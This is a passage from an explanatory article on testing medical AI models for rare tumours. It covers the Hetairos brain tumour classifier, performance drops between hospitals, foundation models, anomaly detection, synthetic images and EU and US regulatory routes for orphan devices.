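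### Hetairos and 102 subtypes of brain tumour

The glioblastoma models only had to outline one kind of tumour. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes Hetairos, which assigns tumours of the brain and spinal cord to one of 102 molecular subtypes, many of them very rare, using only routine stained slides. The reference standard is usually a test of DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical marks on a tumour's DNA. This test costs about €400 per case, takes about two weeks and is unavailable in much of the world.

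Jin and colleagues had 6,115 slides from 4,961 patients at Heidelberg University Hospital. They used 4,803 slides to train Hetairos, 1,102 for internal testing and 210 for a comparison with pathologists. Hetairos uses a pathology foundation model to give each slide a probability for each tumour subtype, and it can also take into account the patient's age and the tumour's location. The highest probability is its confidence score, and Jin and colleagues call a prediction high-confidence if this score exceeds 0.5.

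They then tested the model on ten outside datasets from four continents. Nine appear in the table. The tenth, the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas, has no methylation results, so experts judged whether the predictions were consistent with its written diagnoses.

| Test set | Slides | High-confidence share | Accuracy, high confidence | Accuracy, low confidence | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
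| Heidelberg, internal | 1,102 | 70% | 88% | 46% | 75% |
| Nine outside datasets | 1,796 | 55% | 87% | 45% | 68% |
| EBRAINS atlas | 3,110 | 50% | 86% | 50% | – |
| Heidelberg, prospective | 210 | 63% | 90% | 45% | 74% |

Hetairos's overall accuracy fell by seven percentage points outside Heidelberg, but its accuracy within each confidence group hardly changed. As with case mix, most of the drop came from a change in proportions, in this case a larger share of low-confidence slides. If Hetairos had kept its Heidelberg accuracy in both groups, its overall accuracy outside Heidelberg would have been 0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.46 = 0.69, close to the measured 0.68. A hospital could therefore notice most of this loss without knowing any diagnoses, because more of its slides would get low confidence scores.

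The 68% figure is not a forecast for an eleventh centre. Two sources, University College London and the TCGA collection, supplied 1,267 of the 1,796 slides, and the TCGA slides were all gliomas. Two of the other datasets had only 30 slides each. If Hetairos classified 20 of 30 slides correctly, the exact 95% interval for its accuracy would be 47% to 83%. Jin and colleagues plot the results by centre and report that confidence fell by a similar amount at each, but they give no prediction interval.

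The main external results also exclude 584 slides for which the methylation test itself was uncertain. This makes the reference standard more reliable, but hospitals will still receive such tumours.

### Common subtypes and rare ones

Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common tumours. At a reviewer's request, Nature Cancer's *Peer Review File* includes the mean class accuracy, which counts every subtype equally. It was 47% at Heidelberg and 39% outside Heidelberg. Among high-confidence predictions it was 66% and 56%, well below the 87% to 88% in the table.

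This weakens the argument that low confidence protects patients with rare tumours. Jin and colleagues expect doctors to send low-confidence cases for molecular testing. All 12 subtypes with an average confidence below 0.25 had fewer than 20 training cases. But the mean class accuracy suggests that Hetairos also confidently mistakes some rare tumours for other types. It is unclear how often this happens because many subtypes had only a few test slides.

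One reviewer objected that the model seemed accurate only for the most common classes and that the team had not reduced the model's drop in confidence at other centres. Another reviewer, who praised the study, agreed that both problems remained. The team had tried oversampling, colour augmentation and stain normalisation, with little or no benefit. It replied that the lower confidence was mainly due to domain shift and called this an unresolved problem for the whole field.

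More training data should improve accuracy, but more for some tumours than for others. The team trained 100 models on between 5% and 100% of the available training cases and found that accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of cases doubled. Pituitary adenoma looks so distinctive that one or two training cases were enough for near-perfect accuracy. One type of high-grade glioma was still difficult to identify with 60 training cases, because it resembles the much more common glioblastoma. For such a tumour, the slide may not contain enough information to make the diagnosis.

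### Comparison with neuropathologists and routine cases

Five neuropathologists classified the 210 comparison slides using the same list of 102 subtypes. On average, their first choice was correct for 30% of the slides, compared with 68% for Hetairos. When allowed to name three subtypes, the pathologists included the correct one for 50% of the slides on average, and Hetairos did so for 84%. For subtypes with fewer than ten training cases, the pathologists did about as well as the model.

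In this comparison, Hetairos and the pathologists were given only the stained slide, whereas pathologists normally also know the patient's age and the tumour's location and can order further stains. The slides came from Heidelberg, so the staining and scanning were similar to those in the model's training data. The reference standard was a molecular classification that the model had been trained to predict, and some of its subtypes may be impossible to tell apart by eye. The result shows that Hetairos can predict this classification from a single slide more accurately than these five experts could, but it does not show that Hetairos is better at diagnosis.

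In the prospective evaluation, the team ran Hetairos on 210 new tumours that needed molecular testing between August 2024 and June 2025, without showing its output to the pathologists. Its prediction matched the final diagnosis in 120 of 133 high-confidence cases (90%, exact 95% confidence interval about 84% to 95%). Each report took 12 minutes once the slide was scanned, compared with an average of 12 days for a full diagnosis.

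This prospective test also took place at Heidelberg, where Hetairos was developed. The model has been tested retrospectively on cases from other hospitals, but not yet prospectively on new patients there.

### What a drop at one hospital can mean

When a model does worse at one hospital, a team cannot tell why from the score alone. Different causes affect the results in different ways, so the team can often tell them apart if it has recorded the scanner, subtype, tumour size and source of the diagnosis for each patient.

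| Possible cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The hospital tested few patients | Calculate the exact interval and allow for the number of hospitals |
| Overfitting or leakage | The score also falls for new patients at the original hospital | Test on untouched patients from that hospital |
| Case mix | Scores within each subtype or size group hold up | Compare groups and reweight them to the original proportions |
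| Scanner or staining | Similar tumours score worse on one machine or from one laboratory | Scan the same slides on both machines, or compare matched patients |
| Faulty labels | Independent experts side with the model | Have them review cases without seeing either answer |
| Shifted scores | The AUC holds, but sensitivity or specificity changes | Compare predicted probabilities with actual diagnoses |

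Chance is the easiest explanation to check when a model does poorly at one hospital. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 3% probability of being right for 21 or fewer of 30 patients, so a team that tested it at only one hospital and got such a result would have good reason to look for a cause. But if 25 hospitals each test 30 patients, the probability that at least one of them gets a result this poor is about 50%, even if the model works equally well everywhere.

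Testing on new patients at the original hospital helps to separate overfitting from domain shift. If accuracy is 95% in development, 80% on new patients at the same hospital and 78% at other hospitals, most of the loss is not due to the change of hospital.

Case mix can lower the AUC even when the model works as well as before for every kind of patient, because similar patients are harder to rank than varied ones. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 on outside data. After adjustment for the narrower range of patients in the outside data, the median was 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the loss.

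Several causes often combine to lower a model's performance at a site. In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) divide the drop among known differences between sites, such as patients' other illnesses and imaging settings. They use Shapley values, from game theory, which credit each factor with its average contribution over all the orders in which a researcher could adjust for the factors. For a model that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), the known differences explained up to 60% of the gap between sites. The method can only measure the effects of recorded factors, so it would have been of little use for most of the weak sites in the glioblastoma test.

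When experts check the reference labels, they should review the cases where the model disagreed with the reference standard and also a random sample of those where it agreed. If they review only the disagreements, corrections in the model's favour raise its score, while errors that the model shares with the reference go unnoticed.

### Adjusting the model before use

A hospital that knows why a model's performance dropped may be able to correct the problem. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current glioblastoma models may not be robust enough for widespread use without adaptation to each institution. Performance can differ so much between hospitals that relying on results from elsewhere is unsafe. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), one model's expected agreement with the reference standard was 97.0%, based on the development sites, but its actual agreement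 at the receiving site was 60.2%.

The simplest adjustment corrects for prevalence and needs no local tumour images. If only prevalence differs, the hospital can multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. At the referral centre in the earlier example, 20 of 50 patients had GIST, so the odds were 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. At the general hospital, 1 in 100 had it, so the odds were about 0.01. The ratio is 0.015. If the model gives a patient a 90% probability of GIST, or odds of 9, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.015 = 0.14, a probability of about 12%.

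Adjusting the baseline risk can remove much of the variation in a model's performance between places. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths from breast cancer, tested in eight countries. The prediction interval for its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.41 to 1.58. When researchers re-estimated the baseline death rate for each country and changed nothing else, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08.

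More extensive changes to a model require more patients. In *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) used data from 1,847 patients to adapt a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They redefined one variable, re-estimated the weight of another and added a third. A hospital can collect data on that many surgical patients fairly quickly, but it could not do so for a rare tumour.

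Even choosing a new threshold is unreliable with few tumours. Suppose a hospital has ten local cases and sets the threshold at the ninth-highest score, so that the model finds nine of them. Sensitivity on future patients would average about 82%, but it could easily be as low as 56% or as high as 97%. The hospital would have to wait years for enough new cases to test the threshold, because it used all ten to set it.

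Patients without the tumour are plentiful, so the hospital could instead set the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. This works if the new scanner shifts everyone's scores in the same way. If it makes tumours harder to see, the false-alarm rate will still be acceptable but the model will miss more tumours, and the hospital can detect this only by testing the model on local tumour cases.

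Adjusting a model can also make it worse. If its performance dropped by chance, the hospital would be fitting it to noise, and if the drop came from faulty labels, the model would learn the errors. An adjustment that works at one hospital may not help at another. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), a paper on models built on health records, notes that adding a second site's data can restore performance at that site while performance at a third is nearly random.

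Developers can partly prepare a model for new hospitals by allowing for differences between hospitals while they build it. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) does this for a linear model by giving each hospital its own baseline. This reduced the average squared error at hospitals left out of development from 0.560 to 0.532 (5%), without using any outcome data from those hospitals. The error fell in all ten rounds of testing, but the researchers had chosen hospitals that differed strongly and used a small training set, so the gain at a typical hospital could be different.

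## What can be done when an external test set stays too small

For the rarest tumours, such as intestinal-type adenocarcinoma of the nasal cavity and sinuses, no team will test a model on several hundred patients, however many hospitals join in. Researchers have proposed several ways to work with fewer patients, but most of them make a model easier to train and do little to show how well it works.

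| Response | Effect on training | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a foundation model | Needs far fewer labelled cases | None directly, but leaves more cases for testing |
| Train only on common findings | Needs no cases of the rare disease | Many rare diseases can share one test, but none gets its own result |
| Generate synthetic images | May help | Can expose weaknesses but not measure performance |
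| Pool several rare diseases | More cases and shared features | Gives a precise average that can hide a failure |
| Use a hierarchical model | Can share information between subtypes | Narrows the intervals if the subtypes really are alike |
| Follow new patients over time | None at first | Adds real cases slowly |

### Foundation models

Adapting a foundation model to a rare tumour subtype takes far fewer labelled examples than training a model from scratch, according to the 2026 review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*.

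An early large-scale demonstration was Virchow, a model that Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) pretrained on about 1.5 million unlabelled slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and described in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*. They then trained a small network on top of it to detect cancer in any tissue, and compared this general detector with commercial models built for single organs. The commercial prostate model was trained on 66,713 labelled samples and reached an AUC of 0.995. The general detector was trained on 2,829 prostate samples, about a 24th as many, and reached 0.980. It was also trained on more than 30,000 samples of other tissues, so the true saving in labelled data is smaller than the prostate figures suggest.

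The detector's AUC was 0.950 across 16 kinds of cancer and 0.937 across the seven rare ones. "Rare" here meant fewer than 15 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which includes liver and stomach cancer and helps explain how the researchers had 2,595 specimens for this group. The AUC was lower for cancers of the cervix (0.875) and bone (0.841). At a threshold that caught 95% of the rare cancers, the detector also flagged more than a quarter of the specimens without cancer. It missed some borderline malignant gastrointestinal stromal tumours and flagged some benign ones. The detector did better than the commercial breast model on several very rare forms of breast cancer, but Vorontsov and colleagues note that these comparisons lack statistical power.

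Later work has cut the number of labelled slides to ten or fewer per disease. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models pretrained on pathology images with captions, which can predict what each tile of a slide contains by comparing it with written descriptions. The method trains on the tiles whose predicted label is either normal tissue or the slide's known diagnosis. One labelled slide can therefore supply many labelled tiles, although they all come from the same patient.

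For 30 types of brain tumour, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each type) was 0.679 with ten training slides per type and 0.408 with none. Childhood cancers were harder to classify. On about 1,230 slides from one Shanghai hospital, covering four cancers, the best average was 0.442 with one training slide per subtype, 0.543 with five and 0.551 with ten.

The gain from five to ten slides was small because three of the childhood subtypes had only 10 to 12 slides in all, which the researchers divided about equally between training and testing. To reach ten training slides, they had to use the same few slides more than once.

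Those subtypes also had only five or six test slides each. A model that classified all five correctly could still have a true accuracy as low as 48%. In medulloblastoma, a brain tumour with three subtypes in this dataset, misclassifying one slide of the rarest subtype lowers the balanced accuracy by about six percentage points, as much as misclassifying 30 or more slides of the most common subtype.

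None of these were external tests, because the training and test slides came from the same collections. He and colleagues did take the useful precaution of leaving a foundation model called MUSK out of their tests on TCGA slides, because its developers had pretrained it on TCGA.

A precise estimate of a model's sensitivity takes the same 139 or so patients with the disease, whether the model was trained on thousands of slides or on eight per diagnosis, as in the sarcoma experiment of Chai and colleagues. *Deep Learning-Based Diagnosis of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer from Whole-Slide Histopathology Images* describes a classifier built on a foundation model and tested on outside patients from TCGA. It highlights an accuracy of 0.898 for high-grade serous carcinoma, the most common type of ovarian cancer, and lists the low number of rarer types as a limitation. In *The role of artificial intelligence-based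 foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology*, Cheng and Wong (2025) write of a "validation crisis" in the field, which they attribute partly to foundation models generalising poorly to tasks for which they had no labelled examples.

A foundation model can still help indirectly by leaving more patients for testing. Suppose a team has 100 patients with a rare tumour and would normally train on 80 and test on 20. If a foundation model needs only 30 for training, the team can test on 70, and the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% shrinks from about 13 percentage points to about 7.

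### Flagging what does not look common

Anomaly detection models need no training cases of the rare disease. They learn what common findings look like and flag anything that does not fit. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. Ten common findings account for about 90% of these biopsies. The remaining 10% covered 56 diseases in their data, including many cancers.

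For the stomach, a network was trained to separate small patches of common stomach findings from patches of other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. Other organs are similar enough to make this difficult, so the network has to learn the common stomach findings in detail, and patches of a rare stomach disease tend not to match what it has learned. A second network was trained the same way for the colon. The score for a whole slide is the average score of the 10% of its patches that look most unusual.

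The researchers tested the networks at the Charité hospital in Berlin on 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 of rare ones. The AUC was 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. In an external test at a Munich hospital with a different scanner, the AUC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon, but this test included only 28 rare stomach cases and 94 rare colon cases.

In the Berlin test, 74 of the 200 slides with rare findings came from archives going back to 2000, while the slides with common findings were recent, so a network could have reacted partly to the age of a slide. But the networks also separated diseased patches from common ones with AUCs above 0.90, and maps of their scores highlighted the diseased areas, so age is unlikely to explain most of the result.

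Anomaly detection needs no rare cases for training, and all 56 diseases can be tested together because the model only has to notice something unusual. 200 cases are enough for a reasonable estimate of how often it does. But with fewer than four slides per disease on average, the test cannot show how often the model would miss a particular disease. The model failed to recognise two conditions that barely change the tissue: a harmless brown discoloration of the colon and an infection that forms a thin layer of bacteria on its surface. It could also miss a rare cancer that looks almost normal, and good results on other cancers would not reveal this.

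Dippel and colleagues also estimated how many biopsies the model could clear without a pathologist. With the threshold low enough to catch every rare finding in Berlin, it cleared 36% of common stomach cases but only 4% of common colon cases, or 22% after they excluded the two subtle conditions. LMU's announcement, *AI in medicine*, puts the share that AI could diagnose automatically at a quarter to a third, which fits the stomach results much better than the colon results.

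The researchers set this threshold using the same slides on which they counted the cleared cases, so it might miss some rare findings in new patients. Even if they had fixed it in advance, catching 200 out of 200 would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1.5%, or 15 missed findings a year in a laboratory that sees 1,000 rare findings annually.

### Naming a disease absent from training

Anomaly detection leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. In *Diagnosis by Composition*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify specific liver diseases that their model had never seen. They trained a network on CT scans from one institution, which had collected 15,609 scans of patients with six common liver diseases or none. The network learned 40 findings that radiologists use to describe scans, such as low density or a bright rim after an injection of contrast dye, rather than the diseases themselves.

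Radiologists then defined each disease as a combination of findings, using published criteria. An abscess, for example, has to be fluid-filled and have a bright rim in the early phase after the injection. For each point in the scan, the network estimates the probability of each finding, and a fixed formula combines the ones the disease requires. If these probabilities are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

score = [a₁ × e^(−10a₁) + a₂ × e^(−10a₂) + …]/[e^(−10a₁) + e^(−10a₂) + …]

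This "soft minimum" gives most weight to the smallest value, so one missing finding is enough to rule the disease out. If three required findings have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.60, but the score is about 0.10.

Hou and colleagues tested the model on scans from another institution: 176 with an abscess, 43 with hepatoblastoma (a rare liver cancer of childhood) and 119 without a liver lesion. Neither disease had appeared in training. The AUC was 0.890 for abscess (95% interval 0.851 to 0.924) and 0.829 for hepatoblastoma (0.772 to 0.883). A matching network trained on the names of diseases had AUCs of 0.830 and 0.558. The new model was poor at marking where the lesions were, with Dice scores of 0.24 and 0.29.

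This test was easier than a real diagnosis because the scans without either disease showed no liver lesions. It also did not include hepatocellular carcinoma, the common liver cancer whose definition most resembles that of hepatoblastoma. A harder test used a public collection of 482 scans, in which every patient had one of four liver tumours. On this test, versions of the model trained without the tumour being tested had an average AUC of 0.64, and the version trained on all four tumours had an average of 0.74.

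The researchers also used common diseases as stand-ins for rare ones. They removed each of the six common diseases from the training data in turn, trained a new model and tested it on the missing disease, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93. Any team can do this with plenty of patients, but it tests the method, and a rare disease may behave differently. The formula also requires every finding on a disease's list, so it recognises textbook cases best and could exclude many patients with a rare tumour that varies a lot from person to person.

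### Synthetic images

Researchers can also try to generate the missing cases with software. Most recent generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to real images in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to undo each step. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image. An older method, the generative adversarial network, trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones.

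Training an image generator from scratch takes far more images than are available for a rare disease, so teams usually start with a generator pretrained on other images and fine-tune it on the few they have. DreamBooth does this by linking a handful of images to a new word, so that a prompt containing the word produces variations on them.

In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 103 rare genetic conditions that affect children's faces. They trained six networks only on synthetic images made with DreamBooth, 100 per condition, and tested them on real photographs. The best of these networks chose the right condition 13.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the best network trained on real photographs and about 1% for guessing.

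The test set was too small to show which kind of training is better. Judging from the published percentages, it contained 113 photographs, about one per condition, so the gap between the two networks is about three photographs. The researchers also tried five amounts of synthetic data on each network, and the 13.3% is the best of the 30 results on the test photographs, so it is somewhat optimistic.

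Adding more synthetic images did not always help. Feng and colleagues ranked the images by their similarity to real patients and added them in that order. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 images cut the accuracy of one network from 11.5% to 4.4%, probably because the last images were the least typical. The networks trained without real photographs still depended on real patients, because both the generator and the ranking used their data.

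Alshreef argues that synthetic cases should never be part of a test set that supports a claim about clinical performance. A generator can reproduce only the variation it learned, along with any scanner marks or labelling errors in its source images. If those images came from 20 patients, the synthetic set will lack any subtype that none of the 20 had.

Synthetic test cases also make results look more precise than they are. Suppose a team generates 2,000 images from 20 patients and its model recognises the tumour in 90% of the images. The usual 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 91%, but it describes only the model's performance on generated images. If the model had found the tumour in 18 of the 20 real patients, the exact 95% interval would be 68% to 99%.

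Synthetic images can still be useful in testing, and Alshreef accepts them for simulations and stress tests. A team could generate the same tumour at several sizes or with several levels of image noise and see where the model starts to miss it. A failure would be a good reason to look for real cases of that kind, but a success would prove much less. The team could also measure the gap between its synthetic and real results and correct for it, but having few real cases would limit how precisely it could estimate that gap.

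Alshreef's safeguards mainly target realistic-looking mistakes and leakage. Pathologists, radiologists and other specialists would score each synthetic dataset from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether a tumour's appearance, molecular markers and course fit together. Software would check that the generator had not copied a patient's data. The patients used to train the generator must stay out of the test set, which is hard to ensure when a team repeatedly uses the same few dozen patients.

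### Several rare diseases in one score

Teams can reach a reasonable sample size by combining several rare diseases in one model. This can help training, because different cancers share features such as enlarged, irregular nuclei. Vorontsov and colleagues cite research in which training on several tissues improved detection in each. Combining the diseases' results into one score is riskier than combining their training data.

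Suppose a model for three rare tumours has a test set of 100 patients.

| Tumour | Patients | Found | Sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | 95% | 86% to 99% |
| B | 30 | 28 | 93% | 78% to 99% |
| C | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| All | 100 | 89 | 89% | 81% to 94% |

The combined result looks good and has a fairly narrow interval, but the model misses most of the patients with tumour C. Averaging the three sensitivities with equal weight gives 76%, which gives some sign of the problem. The same thing happened on a larger scale with Virchow, which had an AUC of 0.937 for rare cancers overall but 0.841 for bone cancer.

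Alshreef asks for a separate confusion matrix for each subtype, a table of how often the model gives each answer for patients with each diagnosis. The matrix shows which errors the model makes, and some are more dangerous than others. Mistaking an aggressive tumour for a benign one can delay treatment, while mistaking one slow-growing tumour for another may change little. If a subtype has too few patients for a separate estimate, Alshreef wants the paper to say so and not to present the combined score as evidence of how the model performs on that subtype.

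### Borrowing strength from related subtypes

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one combined score and a separate estimate for each subtype. It assumes that related subtypes have similar but not identical sensitivities, so it pulls estimates based on few patients towards the group average, as with the small hospitals in the last section.

One simple version treats the other subtypes as if they were extra patients:

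estimated sensitivity = (k × group average + tumours found)/(k + patients tested)

Here k is the number of imaginary patients that the group average counts as. It is large if the subtypes behave alike and small if they differ a lot. Suppose the group average is 90%. The model found four in ten cases of tumour C.

| Result for tumour C | Estimate if subtypes are alike (k = 30) | Estimate if subtypes differ (k = 3) |
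|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 78% | 52% |
| 40 of 100 | 52% | 41% |

With ten patients, the estimate depends mostly on k. If k is 30, the 95% interval is fairly narrow, roughly 64% to 89%. If k is 3, it is roughly 26% to 77%, not much narrower than the interval from the ten patients alone. With 100 patients, the tumour's own result affects the estimate much more.

Software estimates k from how much the subtypes' results vary. In this example, 95%, 93% and 40% would point to a small k, but three subtypes are too few to estimate it well. The method is therefore most reliable with many subtypes and a moderate number of patients in each. It works worst for a subtype with unusually poor results, which most needs checking, because the other subtypes pull its estimate upwards. Teams should decide which subtypes count as related before seeing the results, and should publish the raw counts next to the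 adjusted estimates.

### Second-best designs

The surest way to learn more about a model is to test it on more real patients, even if they arrive slowly or come from familiar hospitals. Alshreef lists several designs for teams that cannot assemble an independent cohort, but says all of them provide weaker evidence than a fully independent external test. These proposals are based on existing guidelines, not on a trial comparing the designs.

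Testing on later patients from the same hospital is the easiest option. The hospital with 15 new cases a year would have 45 after three years, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about nine percentage points. That would be enough to detect that a model's true sensitivity is only 60%, but probably not that it is 80%. Alshreef also suggests testing after a change of scanner or laboratory procedure, which introduces some of the differences that a new hospital would.

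Leave-one-site-out testing comes closest to showing how well a model would work at other hospitals. It also makes good use of scarce patients, since each serves as a test case for a model trained without data from their hospital. Ten hospitals with 15 patients each would provide 150 test cases, though none of them would test the model the team finally releases.

During silent running, doctors do not see the model's output, so their diagnoses stay independent of it. The hospital quickly learns about false alarms and technical faults, but in six months it would see only seven or eight patients with the tumour, too few to learn much about sensitivity.

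A registry that follows patients over years can supply enough cases. A tumour with three new cases per 100,000 people a year would produce 1,800 cases a year in a country of 60 million. If one in ten of these patients passed through a hospital that uses the model, the registry would gain 180 test cases a year, more than the 139 needed. Hospitals would have to store the model's output for every patient, and each major update to the model would restart the count. Registries also tend to overestimate sensitivity, because a tumour that both the model and the doctors miss may enter the records late or never. If the doctors saw the model's output, their diagnoses are no longer an independent reference standard.

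Alshreef proposes that teams label their claims "exploratory", "pilot", "externally validated" or "clinically monitored", depending on the evidence, and limit what the model is used for. The main example is a hypothetical cancer centre with a tool for metaplastic breast cancer, a rare and aggressive type. The tool suggests to a panel of specialists which patients might need closer imaging, molecular tests or a referral, but it does not diagnose patients or choose treatments. The panel records every disagreement with the tool. These limits do not make the tool more accurate, but they give specialists a chance to catch its errors.

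### What regulators accept

Regulators in Europe and the United States have special routes for devices that serve few patients, and software that helps diagnose disease can count as a device. In the EU, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance MDCG 2024-10 covers "orphan devices". These are for conditions that affect no more than 12,000 people in the EU a year, and they must either meet a need that existing options don't or offer an expected benefit over those options. A manufacturer may bring such a device to market with limited clinical data if it justifies the gaps, tells users about them and collects more data afterwards.

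Some rare cancers are too common to qualify. In a population of about 450 million, the limit of 12,000 cases a year is about 2.7 per 100,000 people, less than half the usual limit for a rare cancer. Glioblastoma, at three per 100,000, would narrowly fail to qualify. The guidance also concerns the regulation that covers software for reading scans, while software for reading tissue slides generally falls under a separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics.

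The closest route in the United States is the Humanitarian Device Exemption, for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people there a year. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe enough and that its probable benefit outweighs its risks, but does not have to prove effectiveness to the usual standard. A review board or local committee normally has to approve the device's use at each hospital.

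For a diagnostic device, however, the limit of 8,000 applies to the number of people tested, not the number who have the disease. A model that looks for mediastinal tumours on routine chest scans would quickly reach that limit. If one scan in 1,000 shows such a tumour, 8,000 scans would include about eight tumours. The exemption suits a model that doctors use only after they have found a suspicious mass, for example to distinguish between rare tumour types.

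Both routes postpone some of the evidence until after approval, so they depend on someone collecting it then. Alshreef calls on regulators to clarify how requirements for evidence, monitoring, model updates and synthetic data should apply to rare cancers without lowering safety standards.
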